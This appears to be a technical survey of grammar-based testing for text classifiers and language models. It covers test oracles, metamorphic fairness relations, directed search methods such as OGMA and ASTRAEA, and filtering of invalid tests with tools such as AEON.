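A third classifier can help to show which of two disagreeing classifiers is wrong. Rosette and uClassify disagreed on only 44% of random sentences, even though their threshold was higher than that of both other pairs for three of the six grammars, and a higher threshold makes failures more likely. This suggests that Aylien was the one giving wrong answers in the other two pairs, although it may just have returned fewer labels.

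Udeshi and Chattopadhyay also suggest comparing a stable version of a classifier with one under development. The two versions will probably share many mistakes, but that matters less here because the tester mainly wants to know what the update changed.

### Changing something that shouldn't matter

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should or shouldn't change when the input is changed in a given way. It removes the need for a second classifier. Soremekun and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about an enraged CEO and the other about an enraged cleaner. The rule is that replacing one occupation with another shouldn't change the sentiment. Google's service scored one sentence as negative and the other as positive, so it failed the test.

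This is a test of individual fairness, which requires the same output for any two inputs that are alike for the task, even if they differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender or religion. When the output is a number, "the same" needs a tolerance. Soremekun and colleagues had BERT predict a pronoun in a sentence about someone travelling to their hometown. When the traveller was a doctor, BERT gave "his" a probability of 70% and "her" 18%; for a nurse, the figures were 18% and 69%. Changing the occupation shifted each probability by more than 50 points, which fails at every tolerance they tried, but many other results depended on the tolerance. Over the four models they tested on this task, the failure rate was 56% with a tolerance of 5 points and 12% with a tolerance of 30. Like $J$, the tolerance should appear next to any failure rate.

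Group fairness compares rates instead of pairs. In its usual form, it requires every group to have the same probability of a given output, such as a positive label:

$$P(f = + \mid a) = P(f = + \mid b) \quad \text{for all groups } a, b.$$

A classifier can give two groups the same share of positive labels and still fail many individual tests. Suppose that replacing "he" with "she" in 100 sentences changes ten labels from positive to negative and another ten from negative to positive. The shares stay equal, but 20 of the 100 pairs fail. If the groups get matching sentences and each pair must get identical labels, a classifier that passes every individual test also gives both groups the same share. If the shares differ by ten points, at least 10% of the pairs must have different labels.

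Soremekun and colleagues used ASTRAEA's group oracle only for fill-in-the-blank tasks. For each of 43 occupations, they averaged the probability of "his" over about 150 sentences. They then subtracted the median of these averages from each occupation's average and divided the difference by the median absolute difference. An occupation counts as a violation if the result is above 2 or below −2. About 10% of the occupations were violations.

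This condition can be much weaker than the usual one, although they call it stronger. Suppose five occupations have averages of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Their distances from the median are 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40 points, and the median distance is 20, so the results run from −2 to 2 and nothing fails. Now suppose the averages are 48%, 49.5%, 50%, 50.5% and 52%. The median distance is half a point, so the results run from −4 to 4 and two occupations fail. The oracle finds occupations that stand out from the rest, so it can miss large differences in treatment and flag small ones.

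The cut-off of 2 is also less strict than it sounds. Soremekun and colleagues justify it by saying that, with normally distributed data, a value beyond it is an outlier with over 95% probability. That figure fits a cut-off of two standard deviations, but their formula uses multiples of the median distance, which for normal data is only about two thirds of a standard deviation. About 18% of ordinary values would therefore lie beyond the cut-off.

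### When the answer should change

A metamorphic test raises a false alarm when the change to the input also changes the correct answer. Replacing "the farmer" with "the nurse" shouldn't affect sentiment, but it could reasonably change the topic from agriculture to health. Whether a grammar's swaps are valid tests therefore depends on the classifier's task.

A swap can also change more than the tester intended. Soremekun and colleagues tested both direct counterparts, such as "father" and "mother", and arbitrary pairs, such as "father" and "girlfriend", which differ in more than gender. The failure rates were nearly the same (10% and 9%), so the extra difference doesn't seem to have caused many false alarms. Their example for race compares "Tia", usually a woman's name, with "Mark", so if the answer changed, the tester couldn't tell whether race or gender was responsible.

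Even when a swap is clean, a changed answer doesn't prove bias, because the classifier might change its answer whenever any word changes. In ASTRAEA's random phase, sentiment tests for gender, occupation and race failed 6% to 7% of the time. Neutral sentences like "I saw Tia in the market", which Soremekun and colleagues included as statements without discriminatory connotation, failed 14% of the time. One possible reason is that these sentences have no emotion word to indicate the sentiment, so small influences can change the answer. A tester who wants to claim bias should also swap words with no social meaning, such as "market" and "station", and check whether the sensitive swaps fail more often.

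Tests that require equal answers miss errors that the classifier makes consistently. For example, a classifier that labels every sentence positive passes all of these tests. Relations that require different answers can catch it. One such relation is that "The CEO feels happy" and "The CEO does not feel happy" should get different labels.

### How well metamorphic tests work in practice

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 papers, leaving out papers that tested only for fairness or bias. They applied 36 of the relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in about 561,000 tests. The models are now old, but most of the lessons about the oracle don't depend on them.

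On average, 18% of tests failed. The failure rate varied much more between relations (0% to 80%) than between models (14% to 21%). In sentiment analysis, the closest of the four tasks to the classifiers discussed here, 25% of tests failed.

Cho and two other evaluators read 967 of the failures (the introduction gives 937) and judged 62% to be real errors. They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all failures may differ. Still, the result shows that a tester shouldn't report a metamorphic failure rate as an error rate without reading some of the failures.

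The most common cause of false alarms was the altered input. Some alterations were too small to justify a different answer, and others were so large that the meaning was lost. For instance, a relation that misspells words turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing free-form answers. When asked how Charles I and Charles II were related, a model might correctly answer either "son" or "successor".

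A grammar avoids much of this. The program replaces a word in a known position with one the tester has approved, so it doesn't need a language model to rewrite the sentence. (Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, one of the models they were testing, to do the rewriting.) A classifier's fixed labels are also easy to compare, and sentiment analysis had few false alarms from comparing outputs. The tester still has to judge whether the swap should change the answer. Even replacing "great" with "superb" may legitimately raise a sentiment score.

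Cho and colleagues also had human labels for the original inputs, which let them estimate what metamorphic tests miss:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic test passed | 53% | 27% |
| Metamorphic test failed | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in 37% of tests, and nearly three quarters of those tests passed. The proportion is about the same for sentiment analysis alone. A model that misreads a sentence tends to misread the altered copy in the same way. But the 11% in the bottom left includes mistakes on altered copies that the human labels couldn't have revealed.

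Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in five or fewer. They conclude that this isn't a major concern, but it is for a fairness test that runs only once, because the difference between the answers for the CEO and the cleaner may be no larger than the difference between two runs on the CEO. The tester should run each sentence several times and compare the two sets of answers. But repetition won't remove false alarms caused by a bad alteration, and nearly half of those failed all ten times.

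### Building the answer into the grammar

A grammar can give each sentence an expected label by using separate rules for positive and negative emotions, as ASTRAEA's sentiment grammar does. The tester decides once that a word such as "excited" is positive, and every sentence containing that word gets the positive label.

This oracle detects errors even when a classifier gives the same wrong answer to every version of a sentence, or when two classifiers make the same mistake. It also identifies which answer is wrong. Comparing Google's answers for the CEO and the cleaner shows only that they differ, but the expected label for "enraged" shows that the answer for the cleaner is wrong.

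The weakness is that a bad judgement spreads just as efficiently as a good one. Suppose the tester adds negation to the grammar:

```
Sentence → Person "feels" Emotion
         | Person "does not feel" Emotion
```

The program still expects "positive" for "The CEO does not feel excited", because "excited" comes from the positive rule. If half of the sentences use the negated structure, a perfect classifier fails half of the tests. Reversing the label under negation doesn't quite work either. Someone who isn't happy is in a negative state, but someone who isn't enraged may feel nothing in particular. It's safer to attach the label to the whole sentence and leave out the doubtful combination:

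```
Sentence    → PosSentence | NegSentence
PosSentence → Person "feels" Positive
NegSentence → Person "feels" Negative
            | Person "does not feel" Positive
```

Context can also make a constructed label wrong. "The CEO feels excited about closing the hospital" contains a positive emotion, but few readers would call the sentence positive. "Tia was excited until the film began" is negative if it comes from a film review. As the grammar gets richer, the tester has to check combinations of phrases as well as single words, and constructed labels lose much of their appeal.

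It is also not always clear whether the label should describe the writer's sentiment or the emotion a sentence reports. "The CEO feels enraged" reports a negative emotion, but the writer may not share it, so a classifier trained on product reviews could return "neutral" with some justification. It would be much harder to justify a different answer when "CEO" is replaced with "cleaner". The metamorphic test doesn't require deciding which label is right, which is a reason to keep it even when labels are available.

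For a topic classifier, a tester could write a grammar for sentences about football matches and expect the label "Sports". OGMA's grammars can't provide labels like that, because their word lists mix words like "monkey", "pajamas" and "telescope" regardless of topic.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A classifier can give the expected label while relying on irrelevant words. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes an unfavourable book review that a classifier correctly labelled negative with 99.9% probability. The words that contributed most to that label included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Deleting some of the irrelevant words changed the label to positive. Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review of a garage door part changed that review's label to negative.

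Their oracle, TOKI, looks for such cases automatically:

1. It runs the classifier on its training data and collects the words that contributed most to correct answers. A tool called LIME estimates each word's contribution by altering the text many times and fitting a simple model to the changes in output.
2. It groups these words by meaning and keeps the groups closest to the name of the class. For "negative", the resulting keywords might include "worst" and "stupid" but not "script".
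3. For a new correct answer, it finds the most similar collected word for each contributing word, and treats the contributing word as relevant if that match is a keyword. If the irrelevant words contributed more in total than the relevant ones, it flags the answer.

On five collections with about 8,000 human judgements in total, the version with LIME agreed with people 88% to 96% of the time. It caught 64% to 78% of the answers that people considered untrustworthy. (The abstract claims 142% higher accuracy than a baseline that relies on the classifier's confidence. That can't refer to these figures, since the baseline was already right 62% to 94% of the time.)

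The agreement figures make TOKI look more accurate than it is, because untrustworthy answers are rare. In a collection of software issue reports, people judged only 45 of 2,232 answers untrustworthy. A program that never flagged anything would agree with them 98% of the time, while TOKI agreed 96% of the time. The reported rates imply that TOKI caught about 31 of the 45 and raised about 81 false alarms.

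TOKI needs the training data, so it can't be used on most commercial services, and LIME used 5,000 altered copies of each text. Checking with a grammar takes fewer resources. The tester can find out whether "back" pushes a classifier towards "negative" by replacing "the front door" with "the back door" in many sentences and comparing the labels. This works only if the word's effect is strong enough to change some labels. Tung and colleagues altered the book review with an automated attack tool and then with hand-picked synonyms, and the label stayed negative both times, even though the classifier was relying on the wrong words.

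### Choosing an oracle

The choice depends mainly on how much the tester can say about the right answer before running the classifier:

1. If nobody would seriously dispute the label of the generated sentences, build it into the grammar. Add metamorphic tests as well, since the program can reuse the same sentences.
2. If the label is debatable but some change clearly shouldn't affect it, use a metamorphic relation. Swap an unrelated word too, for comparison, and repeat the runs if the classifier's answers vary.
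3. If neither is possible, as with the topic of an arbitrary sentence, use a second classifier with the same set of labels, and preferably a third. Decide how many shared labels are too few, and treat each failure as a sentence to look at rather than a proven error.
4. If no comparable classifier exists, ask people, and choose carefully what to show them.

Careful test selection can help people find many of a classifier's wrong answers while checking only a few tests. With classifiers that were 80% accurate, Groce and colleagues' best selection methods produced sets of 5 to 25 tests in which 80% of the tests failed, at least three times as many failures as random selection found.

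## Steering the search towards failing sentences

OGMA's directed search relies on robustness, the property that a classifier gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If two robust classifiers disagree about a sentence, they should also disagree about most sentences close to it, so failures should form clusters.

The argument for searching near a failing sentence suits differential testing, because it doesn't need the correct label to stay the same. Replacing "dog" with "park" may change what a sentence is about, but if both classifiers keep their old labels, they still disagree. The argument can fail when the grammar supplies the expected labels, because changing one word can change the correct label. For example, a classifier that labels everything positive is wrong about "The CEO feels enraged" but right about "The CEO feels happy".

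Even for differential testing, the inference that a failing sentence has failing neighbours is weaker than it seems. Robustness is about small changes, but OGMA counts two sentences as neighbours if their derivation trees differ in a single word, which is a quarter of a four-word sentence. A neighbour can also pass the threshold when the outputs have hardly changed. Suppose two services each return five labels and share one, which is a failure at $J = 0.15$. If one service replaces a single label after the word is swapped, they may share two, and the neighbour passes.

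Adversarial inputs are texts that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's output. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay accept that these violate the robustness property, but argue that they must be rare because people need specialized techniques to find them. Some later results for language models are compatible with that argument. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, a 2025 paper, describes a greedy search for the most damaging misspellings and word replacements in the instructions given to Llama 3 and Flan-T5, two open-weight models. Without protective measures, performance dropped by 6% to 19%, depending on the setting. Random changes should do less harm than changes chosen for the damage they do, although swapping "dog" for "park" also changes the meaning, which a misspelling usually doesn't.

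A tester can check the assumption before relying on it by drawing a few hundred random sentences, making one swap in each sentence that fails, and seeing whether the new sentences fail more often than the random ones did.

### OGMA's search

The search changes one word at a time:

1. Generate a random sentence from the grammar and test it. This is the current sentence.
2. Pick one of its words at random and find the production rule that produced it.
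3. Replace the word with a different terminal from the same rule, again at random. (If the rule has no other terminal, this word can't change.)
4. Test the new sentence, and record it if it fails.
5. If the current sentence fails and the new one passes, keep the current sentence. Otherwise, move to the new one.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Udeshi and Chattopadhyay illustrate this with "Mary saw my dog", which they assume fails:

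| Current sentence | Swap | New sentence | Result | Next current sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary saw my dog | Mary → Bob | Bob saw my dog | Passes | Mary saw my dog |
| Mary saw my dog | dog → cat | Mary saw my cat | Fails | Mary saw my cat |

They call the return in the first row backtracking. The next swap starts from "Mary saw my cat", so the search can reach sentences that differ by several words from the one it started with, as long as every sentence on the way fails.

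As written, the algorithm also retests the current sentence in every iteration. For a service that always returns the same answer for a given sentence, storing the result would halve the number of calls. With a language model whose answers vary, retesting is useful because a single chance failure could otherwise make the search keep returning to a sentence that normally passes.

### What the search can reach

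A swap never changes the shape of the derivation tree, so a search that starts from "Mary saw my dog" can reach only the 96 sentences with that shape. "Mary" can become "John" or "Bob" but not "my cat", because the search replaces a word only with another terminal from the same rule. The search also can't add a prepositional phrase. Even a run of 2,000 iterations therefore tests only one sentence structure, however many the grammar contains.

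The search also has no guidance until it finds its first failure. The oracle returns only pass or fail, so the search can't rank passing sentences and accepts every swap between them. The search can therefore be slower than random generation. Suppose that only sentences with "cookie" fail. A swap from "Mary saw my dog" picks the noun with probability 1/4 and then "cookie" with probability 1/3, so the first failure takes 12 swaps on average. Independent random draws from the same 96 sentences would take four on average.

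OGMA's results suggest the same problem. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay report that searches starting from a passing sentence needed an average of 25 iterations to reach a failure. Random sentences failed 44% to 73% of the time on average, so fresh draws would typically have found a failure within two or three attempts, although a few difficult grammars may account for some of the gap. In this early phase, the algorithm samples neighbours of a passing sentence, which Udeshi and Chattopadhyay describe as random sampling. If failures cluster, passes do too, so these neighbours are more likely to pass than fresh sentences are. In one run that they plot, the search found no failures for about 200 iterations and then mostly failures for the next 100. It would be better to draw fresh sentences until one fails, and only then start swapping.

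After the first failure, the search always keeps a failing sentence as its current one. Any swap is exactly as likely as the swap that undoes it, so in the long run the search spends equal time on every failing sentence that it can reach through other failing sentences. Call this set $C$, and let $q(s)$ be the probability that a random swap turns the failing sentence $s$ into another failing sentence. The share of tests that fail then tends to

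$$\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{s \in C} q(s),$$

which is the average share of failing neighbours, with each word position counted equally. If failures were scattered at random over the sentences instead of clustering, this would be about the same as the overall failure rate, and the search would gain nothing.

A high failure rate from this kind of search may just mean that the sentences were long. Suppose a fault depends on $r$ particular words in a sentence of $k$ words, and changing any of them makes the sentence pass. A swap hits one of these words with probability $r/k$, so the sentence still fails with probability $1 - r/k$, however rare the fault is in the grammar as a whole. If the fault depends on one word, the failure rate is 75% in a four-word sentence and 90% in a ten-word sentence. The 90% rate is as high as any of OGMA's averages in the main experiments.

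### Two invented cases

Suppose again that exactly the sentences with "cookie" fail. Three names, two verbs and four determiners give 24 such sentences out of 96, so 25% of randomly sampled sentences fail. Once the search has reached a failing sentence, it changes the noun 25% of the time and gets a sentence that passes. The other 75% of the time, "cookie" stays and the new sentence fails. This is three times the failure rate of random sampling, but all of the search's failures come from the same fault.

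These rates count repeated sentences. If each sentence counts once, as in both studies, the advantage doesn't last on such a small set. The search has only 24 failing sentences to find, while its failed attempts to move away from them keep adding new sentences that pass. Starting from a "cookie" sentence, the failure rate among distinct sentences is a little over half after 100 iterations and about 26% after 1,000. OGMA's main grammars allow far more variation, so repetition was a minor problem there.

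For the second case, suppose a sentence fails if it contains both "ate" and "cookie", or both "saw" and "park". Each fault affects 12 sentences, so 25% of randomly sampled sentences still fail. Once a search has found "Mary ate my cookie", changing the name or the determiner gives another failing sentence, but changing the verb or the noun gives one that passes. The search's new sentences therefore fail 50% of the time.

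To get from "Mary ate my cookie" to "Mary saw my park", the search has to change both the verb and the noun. It can change only one at a time, and it rejects both sentences in between, "Mary saw my cookie" and "Mary ate my park", because they pass. It therefore never finds the second fault, however long it runs. Random sampling finds both faults within 35 sentences 98% of the time.

Udeshi and Chattopadhyay tested whether the starting sentence matters, and found that OGMA's failure rate was only about 5% higher when that sentence failed. But a failure rate can't reveal this problem. In the second case, the rate is 50% whichever fault the search finds, and the starting sentence largely determines which one it finds. They also note that OGMA's failures may come from a variety of defects, but the search does nothing to make that likely.

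### Getting away from a cluster

The simplest remedy is to restart from a new random sentence every so often. In the second case, a random start leads to each fault half of the time, so five runs find both with probability

$$1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^5 \approx 94\%.$$

A restart usually changes the sentence structure as well. When failures are common, restarting takes few tests. In the "cookie" case, finding a failing sentence takes four random draws on average. If the search then uses the other 96 tests in a batch of 100 for swaps, it gets about 73 failures rather than 75. If only 1% of random sentences fail, each restart takes about 100 draws, so the tester should restart less often.

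The search could also occasionally accept a passing sentence. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, accepts worse candidates with a probability that shrinks over time. OGMA's search never moves to a passing neighbour. If it did so one time in ten, its failure rate in the second case would fall from 50% to 42%, but it would eventually cross from one fault to the other.

The program can change the structure without restarting by replacing a whole phrase. For example, it can turn "Mary saw my dog" into "the cat in the park saw my dog" by generating a new noun phrase in place of "Mary". It can also exchange two phrases of the same type, which gives "my dog saw Mary". Because these changes are larger, the new sentence is less likely to fail just because the old one did. A sensible search would swap single words most of the time and replace phrases occasionally.

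A graded score helps before the first failure. OGMA computes the Jaccard index and then reduces it to pass or fail, which throws away information. Suppose two services share four labels on a sentence, minus one for each of the words "ate", "my" and "cookie" that it contains. With a threshold of $J = 0.15$, only sentences with all three words fail, which is three of the 96. Starting from "Mary saw my dog", the average number of tests before the first failure is:

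| Method | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| OGMA's search | 49 |
| Fresh random draws from the 96 sentences | 32 |
| Search that rejects any swap that increases the number of shared labels | 13 |

The example suits this search because each of the three words lowers the score separately. If the services shared four labels on every sentence except the failing ones, the score would not guide the search. The index also takes so few values that many swaps will leave it unchanged. Numerical outputs work better because a search could look for swaps that widen the gap between two scores, such as the difference of 1.3 between Google's sentiment scores for the CEO and the cleaner.

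Even with a graded score, a search that always selects for the worst disagreement may keep finding one severe fault and miss the milder ones.

### Choosing words by their failure rate

ASTRAEA doesn't move from sentence to sentence. It runs in two phases and changes the probabilities in the grammar between them.

In the first phase, all alternatives in a rule have equal probability. For each word $w$, the program counts the tests that contain it, $c_w$, and the failing tests that contain it, $e_w$. The second phase uses the observed failure rates $r_w = e_w / c_w$ to choose words from the rules that the tester has selected, such as the list of occupations. It picks each word with probability

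$$p_w = \frac{r_w}{\sum_v r_v},$$

where the sum covers all words in the rule. The other rules keep their equal probabilities. Soremekun and colleagues give 3,000 iterations as an example of a phase's length, and the program computes the weights only once. (It uses the same counts to diagnose which words cause trouble.)

Suppose tests with four occupations fail 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% of the time. The first phase fails 25% of the time overall. The second picks the occupations with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and fails

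$$0.6 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 44\%$$

of the time. In general, if $\bar r$ is the average failure rate of the words in one weighted rule, the new failure rate is

$$\frac{\sum_w r_w^2}{\sum_w r_w} = \bar r + \frac{\text{variance of } r_w}{\bar r}.$$

The whole gain comes from the differences between words. If every occupation fails equally often, the second phase is no better than the first.

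Applied to the nouns in the two invented cases, this method compares well with OGMA's search:

| Method | Failure rate, "cookie" case | Failure rate, second case | Faults found in second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 25% | 25% | Both |
| OGMA's search, after its first failure | 75% | 50% | One |
| ASTRAEA's second phase | 100% | 50% | Both |

In the second case, "cookie" and "park" each fail half of the time in the first phase, while "dog" and "cat" never fail. The second phase therefore uses only "cookie" and "park", and it finds both faults. But these faults depend on pairs of words and each weight applies to a single word, so the weights can't represent that "cookie" fails only with "ate". As a result, the second phase wastes half of its tests on sentences like "Mary saw my cookie".

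The weights can also exclude a word by accident. If a word causes failures in 5% of its tests and has been tested only 20 times, there is a 36% chance that none of those tests failed. In that case its weight is zero, and the generator never picks it again. A common fix is to add one failure and two tests to every word's counts before calculating the rates, so that no weight is zero.

Soremekun and colleagues report that the second phase covered less of the grammar but found more fairness violations. The drop in coverage was largest for the coreference grammar with known answers. Across the three systems tested, the share of that grammar's words that appeared in at least one test fell from 99% to 78%. Of 1,449 possible pairs of sensitive words, the first phase covered 1,445 and the second 649. The lower coverage is acceptable as long as the tester keeps the results of the first phase, which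 tried nearly everything once.

The method works best when the weighted word stays the same within a pair. To test for gender bias, ASTRAEA can weight the occupation and swap "he" for "she", so a failure counts against only the occupation that both sentences share. If the occupations themselves are swapped, a failure counts against both. Suppose the occupations are "cleaner", "CEO" and "farmer", and only "cleaner" causes failures. Every pair with "cleaner" fails, so "CEO" and "farmer" each get a failure rate of 50% from being paired with it.

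### Updating the probabilities repeatedly

Kirschner and Soremekun (2025), in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, present a tool that changes the probabilities after every batch of tests. They designed the tool, FDLOOP, for ordinary software and tested it on 20 Java programs that read JSON, CSS or JavaScript. It works as follows:

1. Parse some sample inputs, and set the probability of each alternative in the grammar to how often the samples use it.
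2. Generate five inputs. Make an altered copy of each, either by changing characters or by exchanging two parts of the derivation tree that have the same symbol at the top.
3. Run the program on all ten and score the results.
4. Take the input with the best score, and set the probabilities again from that input alone.
5. Pick one rule at random and make its alternatives equally likely. Return to step 2.

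One example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and crashes if the second is zero. Most numbers in the samples have several digits, so the initial grammar produces a zero as the second number only 0.36% of the time. Altering a copy of `euclid(21,4)` then happens to produce `euclid(21,0)`, which crashes the program and gets the best score. In that input, one of the two numbers has a single digit, and one of the two uses of the rule for digits produces a zero. Setting the grammar's probabilities from these counts makes the second number zero 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time.

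The reset in step 5 addresses the problem of zero weights, since it can bring back alternatives that the best input didn't use. The score also discourages the tool from finding the same crash repeatedly. For the part of the score that concerns crashes, the number of distinct exception types has a weight of 90% and the total number of exceptions only 10%. (An exception is Java's error signal, and its type indicates what went wrong.)

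It is unclear how much all this helps. In a comparison on ten programs, FDLOOP triggered 14 types of exception, while EvoGFuzz, an earlier tool that also evolves grammar probabilities, triggered seven. The difference was not statistically significant across the programs (p = 0.17). A generator that learned its probabilities from the samples once and used no feedback triggered nine. In a smaller test on four programs, switching off step 5 increased the number of exceptions from 483 to 576 when FDLOOP was set mainly to find exceptions. When FDLOOP had several goals at once, switching off the step reduced the number slightly, from 415 to 400.

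A tester of classifiers would have to change two things. First, the program should learn from all the failing sentences in a batch instead of a single input, and the batch should be much larger than ten. A JSON file may use the same rule hundreds of times, but a short sentence uses most rules once. If the program learned only from "Mary ate my cookie", the grammar could produce just four sentences until a reset, including "my cookie ate my cookie". Second, to reward new types of failure, the program needs another measure of how different two failures are, because a wrong label doesn't come with an exception type.

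### Directed search on language models

One such measure comes from *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues tested assistants that use language models for navigation and for controlling a car's functions, as well as general models' responses to unsafe requests. These systems aren't classifiers, but some of their outputs are similarly easy to check. If the user asks for an Italian restaurant with a rating of at least 4, a program can compare the assistant's suggestion with the request.

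One approach uses no grammar. Each test is a list of features, such as "bar", "Italian", "rating 4", "polite" and "no misspellings", and a language model turns the list into a request like "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4". The features play roughly the same role as the choices in a derivation tree, and a set of constraints rules out bad combinations, such as a type of food for a car repair shop. Eight features with five values each give 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, trying them all would take more than 20 days, so a selective search is more practical.

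The search keeps a population of tests, swaps features between two tests or changes some at random, and gives priority to the tests with the best scores. The scores are graded, and another language model usually judges the responses. In the tool's first version, *STELLAR* (2026), the search looked only for failures. Sorokin and colleagues report that it concentrated on the areas with the most failures and exposed only a narrow set of problems, much as OGMA's search does in the "cookie" case.

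The new version adds two remedies. First, it keeps an archive of failing tests and rewards a new test for being far from everything in it. It measures the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Second, it regularly replaces some of the tests that didn't fail. One variant draws the replacements at random, and the other draws several candidates and takes the one furthest from the archive.

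The evaluation covered five systems and over a million tests. In nearly all configurations, every version of the guided search found substantially more failures than random generation did. Adding the two remedies reduced the number of failures found, but increased the number of types of failure found in all five systems. Choosing the furthest candidate gave the best balance between number and variety. So on real systems too, ranking the methods by number of failures alone would favour a search that finds fewer types of failure.

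A search can also cover kinds of change rather than sentences. *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, a 2025 study of text-generation tasks, compares four search algorithms and a random baseline at choosing combinations of text alterations for testing language models. All four algorithms kept selecting the same three alterations, one that changes how characters look and two that replace or add words with similar meanings. This helps someone who wants a short list of effective tests, but a search that always returns the same three is as narrow as one that always returns "cookie".

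The archive is easy to adapt for a grammar-based test. The program can measure the distance between two sentences without embeddings, by counting the words and rules in which their derivation trees differ. In the second invented case, "Mary saw my park" differs from "Mary ate my cookie" in two words, while "Mary ate the cookie" differs in only one. A search that rewards distance would therefore rank the first sentence, the new fault, higher once it found it, but it would still need restarts or larger changes to find it.

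## Checking the failures and grouping them by cause

A directed search collects whatever the oracle reports as a failure, including failures on meaningless sentences. The tester therefore has to remove these before working out what the remaining failures have in common.

### Sentences with no right answer

Half of OGMA's main grammars can produce sentences without a verb. In Grammars D, E and F, a noun phrase is one of the alternatives for a verb and for a preposition. These are some of the rules of Grammar F:

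```
S  → NP VP
VP → V NP | V NP PP | VP PP
V  → "knew" | "thought" | "looked" | "tried" | "needed" | "stood" | NP
NP → "Alexander" | "Olivia" | "Thomas" | Det N | Det N PP | "I"
```

In all three grammars, the verb rule has seven alternatives, one of which produces no verb. Every sentence uses this rule exactly once, so if all alternatives are equally likely, one random sentence in seven has no verb. Choosing a name for every noun phrase in such a sentence gives, for example, "Alexander Olivia Thomas". OGMA's search can make this worse because it never changes the shape of the tree. A run that starts from "Alexander Olivia Thomas" can reach only the 64 sentences that have one of three names or "I" in each position, such as "I Thomas I". None of these sentences has a right topic, so a disagreement between two classifiers about them doesn't show that either is wrong.

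Udeshi and Chattopadhyay argue that every generated input is valid because it conforms to the grammar. This holds for a parser, since the grammar defines what the parser must accept. But when testing a classifier, the tester chooses the grammar, so users may not consider every input it generates valid.

You also can't tell from the failure rate whether the generated sentences make sense. In the side experiment that compared Google's and Rosette's sentiment services, the failure rate was 24% to 32% for random sentences from Grammars D to F and 26% to 36% for the more sensible ones from Grammars A to C.

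### Sentences the classifier isn't meant for

A sentence can also make sense but fall outside the classifier's intended use. The developers who confirmed the errors OGMA found attributed them to inadequate training on such text, but the classifiers reportedly also need more context than a short text provides.

These two explanations suggest different remedies. If customers will send single sentences, the training data has a gap and the failures are worth fixing. If the service is meant for news articles, a sensible fix is to return no label for very short texts. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay draw no conclusions about longer texts, but a tester can measure how much length matters by writing a start rule that joins five or six sentences on one subject. If most failures disappear in the longer texts, the classifier mainly lacked context.

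### What a grammar checker can show

Soremekun and colleagues checked the sentences from ASTRAEA's grammars with Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant, which gave the 11 sets an average score of 97 out of 100. The complaints were mostly minor, such as American spellings ("laborer"), "feel" instead of "feels", and a duplicated article in "The The Paralegal". They conclude that the sentences are semantically valid.

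The score doesn't support that conclusion, because a grammar checker mainly detects mistakes in form, and "The cookie ate Mary" has none. Grammarly also rated the sentences "Very Engaging" for all three tasks, which is hard to believe of long lists of sentences like "The CEO feels enraged". A fairness test depends on whether two sentences should get the same answer, and a tool that checks one sentence at a time can't determine that.

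The check still takes little effort and is worth running. The neutral sentences got the lowest score, 90, and also failed most often among the sentiment tests in ASTRAEA's random phase. This may be a coincidence, but a tester who sees this pattern should correct the sentences and run them again before blaming the classifier.

*SANE* (2026), a method for testing language models that score text, for instance for toxicity, gives a better list of things to check. It asks three yes-or-no questions about each generated test:

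1. Does the planned change suit what the test is meant to measure?
2. Does the generated text actually make that change?
3. Does the expected relation between the outputs hold for this particular text?

A panel of judges answers three questions about each test, and a test counts only if it passes all three checks. If each check passes 90% of the tests that passed the ones before it, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the tests are valid.

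The second question rarely causes trouble with a grammar because the program makes the swap mechanically. The third question still needs attention. For example, replacing "the nurse" with "the burglar" is harmless in "I saw the nurse in the market" but not in "I saw the nurse in my kitchen".

### How many tests are faulty

Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often existing test generators produce bad tests. They ran four generators that alter words in existing texts, none of them based on a grammar, against classifiers built on BERT. The generators produced 8,000 tests, of which 3,262 failed. Crowd workers then judged 500 of the failures, three workers to a question:

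| Judgement | Share of the 500 failures |
|---|---|
| The correct label had changed, so the failure was a false alarm | 44% |
| The meaning had changed | 71% |
| The text was unnatural | 57% |
| Neither the meaning nor the naturalness was a problem | 15% |

A failure is not necessarily a false alarm just because the test changed the sentence's meaning, since the correct label may stay the same. Changing "at home" to "at cinema" in a film review alters the meaning but not the sentiment. The same change could reverse the correct answer for a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another.

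The problem extends beyond the old generators in this study. In Cho and colleagues' 2025 study, evaluators judged 62% of the failures they read to be real errors, not much more than the 56% here.

### Scoring meaning and naturalness automatically

AEON, the tool that Huang and colleagues built to filter out bad tests, gives each test two scores. The first compares the meaning of the original and the altered text:

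1. Find the places where the two texts differ.
2. Take a window of about five words or word fragments around each place, and use a language model to turn each window, and each whole text, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Compute the similarity of each pair of windows and of the two whole texts.
4. Add 0.1 times the lowest window similarity, 0.2 times the average window similarity, and 0.7 times the similarity of the whole texts.

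AEON uses windows because one changed word barely affects the similarity of two long texts. For example, changing "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece" scored 0.58. The threshold for sentiment was 0.87, so AEON rejected the test.

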